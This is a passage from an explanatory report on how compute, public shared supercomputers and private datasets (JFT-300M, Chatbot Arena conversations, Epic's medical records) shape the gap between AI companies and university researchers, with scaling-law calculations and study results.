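| xAI's cluster, 2024 | 100,000 | 2 days | 18 days |

These times are minimums because they assume that thousands of GPUs work together as efficiently as four do, while large clusters lose time to communication and broken parts. The estimate for Pythia may also be too high. It is close to the roughly 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP that four A100s would complete in 18 days at their full advertised speed, and real training seldom gets so close to the maximum. If Pythia took less compute than the formula suggests, the ratio to a frontier model is even larger. Four GPUs could not hold a frontier model in memory, so the figure of 2,700 years only illustrates the size of the ratio. The table covers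 one training run, but a company also pays for experiments beforehand and further training afterwards.

### Diminishing returns

A model trained with 56,000 times as much compute is not 56,000 times as good. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law that depends on compute alone:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

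The formula gives a reducible loss (the part above 1.7) of about 0.54 for the small Pythia's 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP and about 0.10 for 10^26 FLOP. The extra compute cuts this loss by a factor of only 5.4. The difference of 0.44 is still large, about seven times the 0.06 that separated Gopher from Chinchilla. The formula slightly underestimates Pythia's loss because it assumes the best possible division of compute between model size and text.

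Gundlach and colleagues argue that this kind of gap grows at first and then shrinks. They compare a small laboratory that always spends $1,000 on a training run with a company that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Two trends help both of them. Cheaper hardware gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and better training methods make each operation about 2.8 times as effective. The small laboratory's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 3.9 a year, and the company's by 14. Since $1,000 bought about 10^20 FLOP, the gap in loss after t years is

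gap = 1070 × [(3.9^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)]

The gap starts at zero, reaches about 0.20 after a little over three years, and falls to about 0.09 after ten. By then the company is spending about $340 million per run, 340,000 times as much as the laboratory. The gap shrinks because both models are approaching the same floor of 1.7, and the company's model is so close to it that more compute hardly helps. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With a smaller one based on Kaplan and colleagues' work, the gap would take about ten years to peak.

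*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two effects of cheaper compute. More people can reach a given level of AI capability (the access effect), and everyone, including the largest company, can reach a higher level than before (the performance effect). Cheaper chips can therefore let a university match last year's best models while the largest companies build better ones.

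The evidence fits the prediction better for running models than for training them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between the best commercial model overall and the best one costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens closed quickly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. When they held model size fixed, as a rough stand-in for a small training budget, the gap stayed level or grew. In more recent tests, the UK's AI Security Institute also found a narrowing gap between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, but companies trained those two models too.

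### Which abilities converge

Some of the same researchers later found that the conclusion depends on how one measures ability. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved that the gap always closes in the long run if the score has an upper limit, such as 100% on an exam. If the score has no limit, then under a mild condition on its growth, the gap closes only if the score rises more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. If the score rises in proportion to log C or faster, the company keeps a permanent lead.

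The same two models can look close on one kind of score and far apart on the other. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, the small model fails at 1% of them, and the failure rate falls in proportion to the reducible loss. A model trained with 56,000 times the compute would then fail 5.4 times less often, at about 0.18% of steps. On a ten-step task, the small model would succeed 90% of the time and the large one 98%. A researcher who checks the work every ten steps would hardly notice the difference. But the longest task each model could finish half the time would be about 70 steps for the small model and 375 for the large one, and that ratio would not shrink if both failure rates fell by the same factor.

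Stronger computers may keep improving chess programs indefinitely, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so the gap has closed for anyone who only wants to beat humans. The same is largely true for a biologist who needs a model to label cells correctly. The gap remains for a university group trying to build an agent that completes long software projects, because each increase in the length of project it can handle is useful. Fogelson and colleagues also point out that even the gaps that eventually close grow first, possibly for years.

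Loss also leaves out some of what companies use compute for. After pretraining, they train models further by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good answers, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model holds for this kind of training, since it lets an AI learn things that are not in human text.

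### Methods that universities cannot use

In the calculation above, the small laboratory gets the full benefit of better methods, a factor of 2.8 every year. Without that benefit, the gap would close much more slowly. The laboratory may get less than the full benefit because some methods work well only in very large training runs and companies keep others secret.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the evidence on the first point. One estimate, based on 231 language models, is that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023 (margin of error 4.5 to 14.3 months), which gives roughly the factor of 2.8. In a second estimate, researchers retrained older designs with and without individual improvements and extrapolated the results to larger scales. Improvements over those years added up to a 6,930-fold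 gain in efficiency, but 2,700-fold of it depended on scale. The remaining factor of about 2.6, or about 9% a year, applied to runs of any size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates scale dependence with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only part of the network. It might make a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

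Small runs have improved faster than the second estimate suggests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the best public designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP per run. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han measured ability on ten fairly easy tests, so the figure may not carry over to harder skills.

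The forecast depends heavily on which of these figures is used. If the company and the small laboratory both gain the full factor of 2.8 a year, the gap after ten years is 0.09, as before. If the company still gains 2.8 but the laboratory gains only 1.9, the gap is about 0.18, and if the laboratory gains 9% a year, it is about 0.43. The gap eventually closes in all three cases, as Fogelson and colleagues note, but in the last one it takes decades.

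Secrecy has the same effect, since a university cannot use a method it has never heard of. The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's main models since GPT-3.5, and acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All 13 models were tested on how well they predicted the same code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

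More compute alone is unlikely to explain the steeper curve. Under a scaling law, each further fall in loss takes more compute than the last, so steady growth in compute should make the curve flatten. Better methods or better data could make it steeper. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, because OpenAI keeps the details of its largest models secret. But if unpublished methods account for much of the change, universities have missed a large improvement, and Gundlach and colleagues' assumption that progress is shared no longer holds at the frontier.

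*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, suggests a less dramatic explanation in which OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused compute all at once. In that case, the steep fall is a one-time catch-up, and the slope from 2022 to 2026 was unusually shallow. But part of the fall would still come from research that OpenAI did not share.

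The faster fall in loss has also not yet produced an equally sudden rise in measured ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of capability stayed on their earlier trends. METR researchers tentatively attribute this to differences in how well models turn longer outputs into better answers. Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer Kaplan published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), also falls over time. Neither company has given outsiders what they would need to reproduce the improvement.

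### What shared public computers provide

Governments have responded by paying for computers that many universities share. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, data, models and software from government agencies and companies. A pilot began in January 2024 and reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The NSF counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners.

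In September 2026 the NSF awarded the San Diego centre $35 million over five years to set up an operations centre for NAIRR with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre will coordinate the organisations that supply computing time, run a single national website where researchers can find and request it, and train users. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the call for proposals, the award pays for operations, management and coordination but not for research or new infrastructure, so none of it will buy GPUs. NAIRR will therefore have only as much computing power as agencies and companies choose to contribute. By comparison, Harvard alone may spend $25 million on GPUs.

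It is also uncertain whether shared computers reach the universities that need them most. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* examines earlier US sharing programmes. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities (those with the most research activity) made up about 71% of users and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Some concentration is natural because these universities also do most of the research, but applying takes time and expert help, which smaller institutions often lack. The NSF's current award for ACCESS, its main programme for sharing supercomputers, ends in 2027, and the permanent form of NAIRR is still being worked out.

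The UK has bought supercomputers specifically for AI. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. Scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small firms can use them for free, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), Isambard-AI has 5,444 GPUs, more than a thousand times as many as the typical academic in the 2024 survey could use.

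*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises a largely positive evaluation of AIRR that the government commissioned from the consultancy London Economics. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Most thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. These are users' own judgements and do not show what they would have achieved without AIRR. Capacity was sufficient during the evaluation period, but London Economics saw signs that demand was beginning to strain it, partly because the government now also offers computing time to start-ups through its Sovereign AI fund.

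Newer machines are also overtaking AIRR's. Isambard-AI fell from the 11th most powerful supercomputer in the world in November 2025 to the 15th a year later, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. The government plans to make AIRR 20 times as large by 2030. That means growth of about 82% a year from 2025, close to Shu and colleagues' estimate of 78% for industry, so the plan would roughly stop the gap with companies from widening but would not close it. Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 109,000 H100s, slightly more than xAI used for one model in 2024. Part of the expansion is a £750 million supercomputer expected to open in 2030, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*.

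A second consultancy, Technopolis, estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of the UK's demand for advanced computing and just under a third of academic use. Salmon notes that the Technopolis survey probably overrepresented people who already use those facilities. Technopolis also estimated demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year. Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million of those hours, or about 0.1%, even if it ran day and night, so the 15% cannot be a share of them.

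Switzerland's 10,000 H100s give its universities more AI hardware than Isambard-AI gives those in the UK. The European Union and its partners fund supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, only part of which is for AI. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that Australia's public supercomputers are overstretched, and that academics are turning to private ones that may not suit their work.

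These machines are too small and too widely shared for universities to build frontier models on them. Isambard-AI would need about 11 months with no other work to train a model using 10^26 FLOP, and by then companies would have moved on to newer models. If all 414 university projects ran on it at once, each would get about 13 GPUs. A government could instead give the whole machine to one national project, but hundreds of others would lose access.

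Shared computers are much better suited to inventing methods. Barnett projects that the median new method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Isambard-AI could run five projects of that size at a time, and Harvard's cluster could run one if the institute lifted its limits. A group with four GPUs would need someone else to test whether its idea works at that scale.

Shared computers also help scientists who want to use current models, since the larger open-weight ones need many GPUs to run or fine-tune. They help researchers check companies' claims only when outsiders can download the model, because extra GPUs don't provide access to a closed model's parameters or training data.

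## What private datasets give companies

Universities that lack GPUs can apply for time on a shared machine, but they can seldom get a company's training data. How much this hurts open research depends on how much the private data improves a model and whether outsiders could assemble equally good data.

### Four kinds of private data

Companies keep four main kinds of training data to themselves: records of how people use their products, web pages they gathered and filtered in secret, material they bought, and practice tasks they built for training. Outsiders would face a different obstacle in rebuilding each kind.

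Records of product use include searches, clicks, purchases and conversations with chatbots. *Data Focus and Control of Digital Infrastructures* gives Google's position in web search, Meta's in social media and Amazon's in online shopping as examples of how concentrated this data is. Money alone cannot recreate the records, because they exist only if many people use a product. University groups can come closest by offering the public a useful free service and recording how people use it. Academics did this in 2023 with Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and had recorded about two million comparisons by early 2025.

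Some private datasets, such as DeepMind's MassiveText, consist mostly of public web pages, but the company keeps secret which pages it chose and how it cleaned them. An outsider can build a similar dataset by paying for engineers and computers, and public datasets have become much better, as Patel and Han's 12-fold gain in training efficiency shows. But nobody outside the company can tell how closely the new dataset matches the original. Some of the original pages may also have disappeared, or their owners may now block automatic copying.

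The obstacle to buying data is usually the price. Even at ImageNet's reduced rate of about $100,000 per million images, labelling 300 million would cost $30 million, slightly more than Harvard may spend on its second GPU cluster. Without the shortcuts, it would cost $3 billion. Labels that need a doctor or an experienced programmer cost far more than a cent each. Licences are less predictable, because a publisher can sell the same archive to several companies or promise it to one, in which case no one else can buy it.

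Each practice task for reinforcement learning needs an automatic way to check the model's answer. A task might be a faulty piece of software together with tests that it will pass once the model has repaired it. Anyone who knows what such tasks look like can write more of them, and the main expense is skilled labour. Finding out which of many thousands of tasks improve a model is probably harder, because it takes repeated training runs. If a company has done those runs, outsiders could reproduce its list of useful tasks only by using a similar amount of compute.

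### Google's 300 million images

The best-known measurement of what private data adds comes from Google's image collection JFT-300M. The pictures came from the web, and Google labelled them with an algorithm that, according to Sun and colleagues, combined signals from web pages, the links between pages and feedback from users. The algorithm started from more than a billion pairs of images and labels and kept the 375 million most reliable, covering 300 million images in 18,291 categories. About 20% of the labels were still wrong. For example, the algorithm confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. The categories were also very uneven in size, with more than two million pictures of flowers and 131 of train conductors.

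Distillation means training a small model to copy a large one. Researchers at Cornell University developed the idea, and nearly a decade later Geoffrey Hinton's team at Google extended it to neural networks. Google's private speech and image data allowed the team to show that distillation worked at scale.

Sun and colleagues pretrained one version of ResNet-101, a standard image model, on JFT-300M and another on the 1.2 million labelled images of the ImageNet contest. They then fine-tuned both versions on the same public datasets for several tasks. The scores below run from 0 to 100, but each task has its own measure, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

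| Task and test set | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on JFT-300M | Pretrained on ImageNet, then JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | 77.5 | 79.2 | Not reported |
| Finding objects (COCO) | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Finding objects (PASCAL VOC 2007) | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| Outlining objects (PASCAL VOC 2012) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| Locating people's joints (COCO) | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

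JFT-300M helped on every task, by between 1.7 and 5.1 points, but it took 250 times as many images to do so. To see how the gain depended on size, the team also trained on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images. For finding and outlining objects, the score rose roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of images:

score = a + b × log(number of images)

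Each tenfold increase in data adds about the same number of points to a model's score. As long as this holds, a company with ten times a university's data leads by the same margin whether the two have 300 million and 30 million images or 30 million and 3 million. *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Gupta, 2017), Google's summary of the work, describes 300 million images as a step toward datasets of a billion or more.

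Larger models gained more from the data. On COCO, switching from ImageNet to JFT-300M raised the score of a 50-layer model by 1.87 points and that of a 152-layer model by about 3. The number of categories made little difference. With 30 million images, a model trained only on the categories that matched ImageNet's scored 31.2, and one trained on all 18,291 categories scored 31.9.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of data as cleanly as the straight line suggests. Each JFT sample went through the model four times, so a model with ten times as many images also got ten times as much training. The ImageNet model processed roughly 160 million images, counting repeats, and scored 34.5 on the team's own COCO test. The model with 30 million JFT images processed about 120 million and scored 31.9. With similar amounts of training, 1.2 million carefully labelled public images gave a better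 score than 25 times as many noisy private ones. The model trained on the full JFT-300M scored 35.0 after processing nearly 400 million images, a little more than one pass through the collection, and 36.8 after four passes. Those four passes took two months on 50 K80 GPUs. Sun and colleagues thought they had still underestimated the value of the data, because they had stopped early and used settings that researchers had worked out on a million images.

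A university could now afford the hardware for the training run, but it still has no access to the images. At advertised speeds, a single H100 performs more operations per second than the original 50 K80s combined, partly because it can use lower-precision numbers.

### Size and exclusivity

Google later built JFT-3B, with nearly three billion images and about 30,000 labels. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) used it to train vision transformers, models that treat an image as a sequence of small patches. Researchers have since learned to train these models well without JFT. A model with about 300 million parameters had an ImageNet error of 27% at best when trained on 30 million images, but reached 19% on the larger sets. The smallest model, with about five million parameters, performed the same regardless of the number of images. Only the largest models still improved between one and three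 billion images, and their gains had begun to level off. The best model, with nearly two billion parameters, classified 90.45% of ImageNet's test images correctly, a record at the time.

The study also replaced JFT-300M with JFT-3B without changing the model or the length of training. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by about one percentage point for both small and large models. The improvement appeared before the model had seen 300 million images, so fewer repeated images cannot be the only cause. The newer collection was probably better chosen or better labelled. To match it, an outsider would therefore need to copy Google's selection as well as its number of images.

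Google's models improved because these datasets were large, and the models would have scored just as well if everyone had been able to download JFT. Keeping the data private gives Google an advantage over other groups only until they can find equally good data elsewhere. Public data is enough to study the general pattern of scaling. *Scaling Vision Transformers* repeated its experiments on between one and 13 million images from ImageNet-21k, a larger public version of ImageNet, and found a scaling law of the same form.

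In 2017, it was unclear whether public data could also match the top of the range. An earlier group had trained on YFCC-100M, a public collection of 100 million Flickr photos, and found that object detection stopped improving. Sun and colleagues suggested two reasons. Flickr's photos are less varied than those on the whole web, and their labels are noisier because they lack Google's feedback from users. The earlier group had also used smaller models. Outsiders could train bigger models, but they could not rebuild Google's labels. Sun and colleagues thought model size mattered more, and later events mostly support them. Outsiders have since used data from the open web to train strong public rivals to CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and captions.

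Secrecy also makes research harder to check, regardless of who has the best model. Nobody outside Google can verify JFT's 20% error rate or look for harmful or biased labels. When a Google paper reports a new model design trained on JFT, readers may not be able to tell how much of the improvement came from the design rather than the data. Outsiders can settle this only if the paper also gives results on a public dataset, as *Scaling Vision Transformers* does.

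### User data from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena gave academics a chance to collect the kind of data that normally belongs to companies. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The votes are used to produce a public ranking that companies care about a great deal. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found that most of the data went to a few companies.

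Companies receive unequal amounts of Arena data partly for technical reasons. When a company runs its model on its own servers, the Arena has to send it every question the model answers. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can ask the Arena for at most 20% of the data on its own model's battles, or wait for the public releases. The Arena also decides how often each model appears. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the start-up Reka's highest share was 3.3%. Companies could increase their share by testing several unreleased versions at once, as Meta did with 27 before releasing Llama 4. When Singh and colleagues entered three versions of a model instead of one, their own share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They saw no academic laboratory testing unreleased models.

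"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models in the study together received 29.7%, and the 41 fully open ones 8.9%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, which is 68 times the combined share of four non-profits, the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and the University of California, Berkeley.

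To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a language model with seven billion parameters. All three had the same amount of training, but Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of it. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%, which is level with the Llama model.

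The benefit did not carry over to other skills. The three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU's exam questions. The model seems to have learned from Arena data what Arena users ask and what kind of answer they like. Knowing the questions helps partly because they recur, and about 7% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Recent data is more useful than old data because the mix of questions changes. The share in English fell from over 80% to nearly half in less than two years.

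LMArena, which runs the site, disputes several of these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It gives the share of open models as 40.9% and says Singh and colleagues left out open-weight models such as Llama. This disagreement is mostly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. Both totals include models from Meta and Google, so neither contradicts the finding that academic laboratories received about 1% of the data.

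LMArena's objection to the 112% figure is stronger, because the experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed list of questions scored by an AI judge, rather than human votes. Singh and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's human rankings. That correlation may be weaker for models trained on Arena conversations, because they could learn features that please an AI judge more than a person. The experiment covered one model size and three training mixtures, so it is good evidence that the data helps but weaker evidence for how much.

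The two sides also disagree about how much a company can raise its score by testing many versions and publishing only the best. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of 50 to 100 points. LMArena calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. It explains that the simulation's result depends on how widely its designers let the scores vary. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply did not address the unpublished scores. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and LMArena's business depends on its reputation for fairness.

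LMArena does not deny that leading companies receive more questions. It shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer good answers. This is reasonable for a website, but it gives companies with good models more data to improve them.

A small amount of data made the difference. The copy with 30% Arena data trained on about 50,000 conversations, and the Arena has published a set of 100,000. A university could therefore have obtained much of the benefit from public data, though the questions would have been older.

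### Medical records

Some datasets would stay private even if their owners had no competitors, because they contain other people's confidential information. Epic Systems, an American company, makes software that many hospitals use to keep patient records. These hospitals can contribute to Cosmos, a shared database of records without names or other identifying details. A council elected by the participants governs it. In August 2025, Cosmos covered more than 300 million patients and 16.3 billion encounters, such as appointments and hospital stays, from 310 health systems.

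In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), Waxler, Blazek and colleagues trained a family of models called Comet on part of this database. They kept adults with at least two face-to-face visits within two years, which left 118 million patients. They turned each patient's history into a sequence of tokens for diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures, test results and the time between them. Comet learned to predict the next token, as a language model does with text. To estimate a patient's risk of an event, it simulates many continuations of their history and calculates the share in which the event occurs. If six of 60 simulated futures contain a stroke, the estimated risk is 10%.

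The researchers tested Comet on 78 tasks, using patients left out of its training. They also trained a separate model for each task on up to five million patient histories. The largest Comet model, with a billion parameters, matched or beat these specialised models on most tasks without task-specific training. One common measure is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who later had the event than to one who did not, where 0.5 is chance. For predicting whether a patient would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of discharge, Comet scored 0.770 and the best specialised model 0.717.

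Comet did worse elsewhere. For patients with high cholesterol, the specialised models beat it at predicting every heart and blood-vessel disease tested, and the researchers do not know why. In predicting the first appearance of a disease in the general population, it won on only one of six diseases by the measure above, but on all six by another measure that suits rare events better. Comet could often identify the right disease weeks before the diagnosis, but it may have done so partly by inferring what doctors already suspected from the tests they had ordered.

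A university could get almost everything it needed to build Comet except the records. Comet uses the published design of Qwen2, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Training the largest version of Comet took about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which four A100s could complete in four to five months, and Harvard's Kempner cluster in about five hours, at the speeds calculated earlier. Even Epic was short of data. The training set held 136 billion tokens, and the largest model trained on 1.7 trillion, so it went through every record about 12 times.

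Epic has since drawn more from similar records by improving its methods. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 4.3 billion parameters. The new model processed 56% fewer tokens than its predecessor, although it needed 2.2 times the compute, and it generally did as well or better on the tasks that both could do. Its errors in predicting laboratory results were 18–46% smaller. The estimate of the best ratio of training tokens to parameters fell from about 1,000 to about 75. Nagarathnam and colleagues added new kinds of records, such as blood pressure, changed how they turned records into tokens, and improved the training settings. The amount of data a model needs thus depends heavily on how well its makers use it, even when nobody else has the data.

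Outsiders can check some of this work. Epic has published the model's structure, its training settings and the rules for turning records into tokens, so a hospital could try the method on its own patients' records. Another group had already found a similar scaling law on MIMIC-IV, a dataset of a few hundred thousand patients' records that researchers can apply to use. As with ImageNet-21k, the smaller dataset was enough to find the pattern, but researchers cannot use it to confirm the results at full scale.

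Epic gives full access to its Cosmos data only to the health systems that contribute to it. Since February 2026, researchers there have also been able to use the first Curiosity models, the largest of which matches the largest Comet model in size and training. A scientist at a participating university hospital can therefore test Epic's claims, while a scientist at a university without one has to rely on the papers. Most of the researchers behind both papers work for Epic, and Comet was tested on patients from the same database it was trained on. Nagarathnam and colleagues call for tests in new settings and on particular groups of patients.

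### When a data lead lasts

Google and Epic both published their methods in detail but kept their data private. Economic theory can explain this choice. *Profiting from Artificial Intelligence* (Hartmann, 2020), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, uses case studies and a survey to examine when data gives companies an advantage. Companies have been doing less scientific research overall but much more AI research. Hartmann explains part of this by treating data as a complementary asset, something a company needs in addition to an invention to make money from it. If a method is worth most to whoever has the data, a company gives away little by publishing it.

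This would also explain why some companies have recently become more secretive. Several leading laboratories have very large collections of web text, so data gives each of them less protection from competitors, and a rival could use a published method immediately. Google DeepMind's delays in publishing work on generative AI are consistent with this explanation, although the company may have other motives.

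Some academics have a better chance than others of working with private data. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that companies bring computers and private datasets to joint research, while leading universities bring trained scientists. They compared AI conferences with other computer science conferences to estimate what would have happened without the rise of deep learning after 2012. Universities ranked in the world's top 50 published about 40 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have, while those ranked between 201 and 300 published 14 fewer. They attribute the difference mainly to computing power and do not estimate the effect of data separately. But if researchers usually have to work with a dataset's owner to use it, those at less famous universities will find it harder to get access.

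Having more data than a competitor does not always help. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied how accurately Amazon could forecast its sales. A retailer's data can grow in two directions: it can cover more products (N), or it can follow each product for more time periods (T). In theory the forecast error should shrink in proportion to

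1/√N + 1/√T

Amazon's sales forecasts improved as products built up a longer history, but adding more products made almost no difference. Its enormous range therefore gave it little advantage in forecasting the sales of any one product. Results from the image dataset JFT-300M were loosely similar, in that more images improved the models but more categories did not.

Even the useful kind of data gives a shrinking advantage under this formula. Suppose an established shop has 200 weeks of sales records and a newcomer has 50. If only the history matters, the newcomer's error is twice as large, because √(200/50) = 2. After another 200 weeks, the shops have 400 and 250 weeks, and the newcomer's error is only about 26% larger. The newcomer cannot buy the missing weeks, but it can narrow the gap by waiting. The result comes from one retailer, Amazon, and outsiders cannot repeat the study because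 its sales data is private. It also concerns forecasts of single products, while a foundation model may gain from breadth in ways that a sales forecast does not.

A company can keep its lead longer if its data helps it collect more. *Layered Data Layered Power* (2026) describes how large platforms use what they know about their users to make leaving difficult and to enter neighbouring markets, which gives them more data. Bajari and colleagues measured how much forecasts improve with more data, not this feedback loop. A platform can grow through the loop even if each additional record improves its product only slightly. On Chatbot Arena, better models appear more often, so their developers collect more questions. But those questions go out of date, so a company that loses its place near the top would soon lose most of the benefit.

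Google's lead in images weakened once outsiders could gather similar numbers of pictures and captions from the web. Epic's lead in health records is likely to last longer. A competitor would have to persuade hundreds of health systems to share their records, and Waxler and colleagues found that performance on most of their tasks was still improving as the models grew. National health services are probably best placed to match Epic, because they already hold the records of whole populations.

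## How far better models can be built on small data

A university that cannot get a company's dataset can try to learn more from a smaller one. Many published methods are meant to do this, but the term "small data" covers three different situations, and only one of them lets a university do without large datasets.

In the strictest sense, learning from small data means training a model from random parameters on few examples in total. People also use the term when a model pretrained on a very large dataset needs only a few examples to learn a new task. *Scaling Vision Transformers* reports that Google's largest model classified 84.86% of ImageNet's test images correctly after learning from ten labelled pictures per category, or 10,000 in all, but the model had already pretrained on nearly three billion private images. A small dataset can also consist of the most useful examples from a huge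 pool, selected by researchers.

Training a model without a large dataset means using few examples in total. Fine-tuning on a few examples depends on whoever paid to pretrain the model, and selecting a few examples from a larger pool depends on whoever holds that pool. This dependence may not matter much to a university as long as others keep releasing models and data.

### What a small dataset leaves out

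A model's error falls slowly as its data grows, partly because most new text repeats what the model has already learned. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write that a few subjects appear on a great many web pages and most appear on hardly any. If a model has to see a fact about 100 times to learn it, a fact that appears once in a million tokens takes 100 million tokens to learn, and one that appears once in a billion takes 100 billion. Each tenfold increase in text teaches the model facts that are ten times rarer, but they come up so seldom that knowing them improves its average prediction only a little.

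In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used trivia questions to measure how a model's accuracy varies with the number of relevant documents in its training text. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They tested several model families, including BLOOM, whose training text is public. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training text held around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it held around 10,000. The counts are rough, because in a sample of 300 documents marked as relevant, only a third contained the full answer and another 27% contained some useful information.

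Two checks suggest that models don't do worse on rare facts just because those questions are harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the public web collection C4, deleted the documents relevant to a sample of questions, and trained it again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong.

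"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" concludes that moderately more web text would not help much, because the same facts were common or rare in all five public collections it compared. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but extrapolation from BLOOM suggests that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well. The paper found retrieval more promising. In retrieval, a search program finds a relevant document and gives it to the model along with the question. When the search succeeds, the model needs far less training text on the subject. A university can afford this, provided it has access to the documents.

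Retrieval supplies facts, but a small or narrow dataset can also leave out skills. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered a public web collection down to 88 billion tokens of material that American children meet by the age of about 11. They trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on it, and matching models on the same number of unfiltered tokens. Larger models trained on the filtered text were better at primary-school mathematics and slightly better at the problems that come next. They improved little at more advanced work, even with further training on mathematics problems or worked examples in the question. Li and colleagues conclude that the pretraining text limited what the models could do. They tested this only up to five billion parameters, and much heavier reinforcement learning might still raise that limit.

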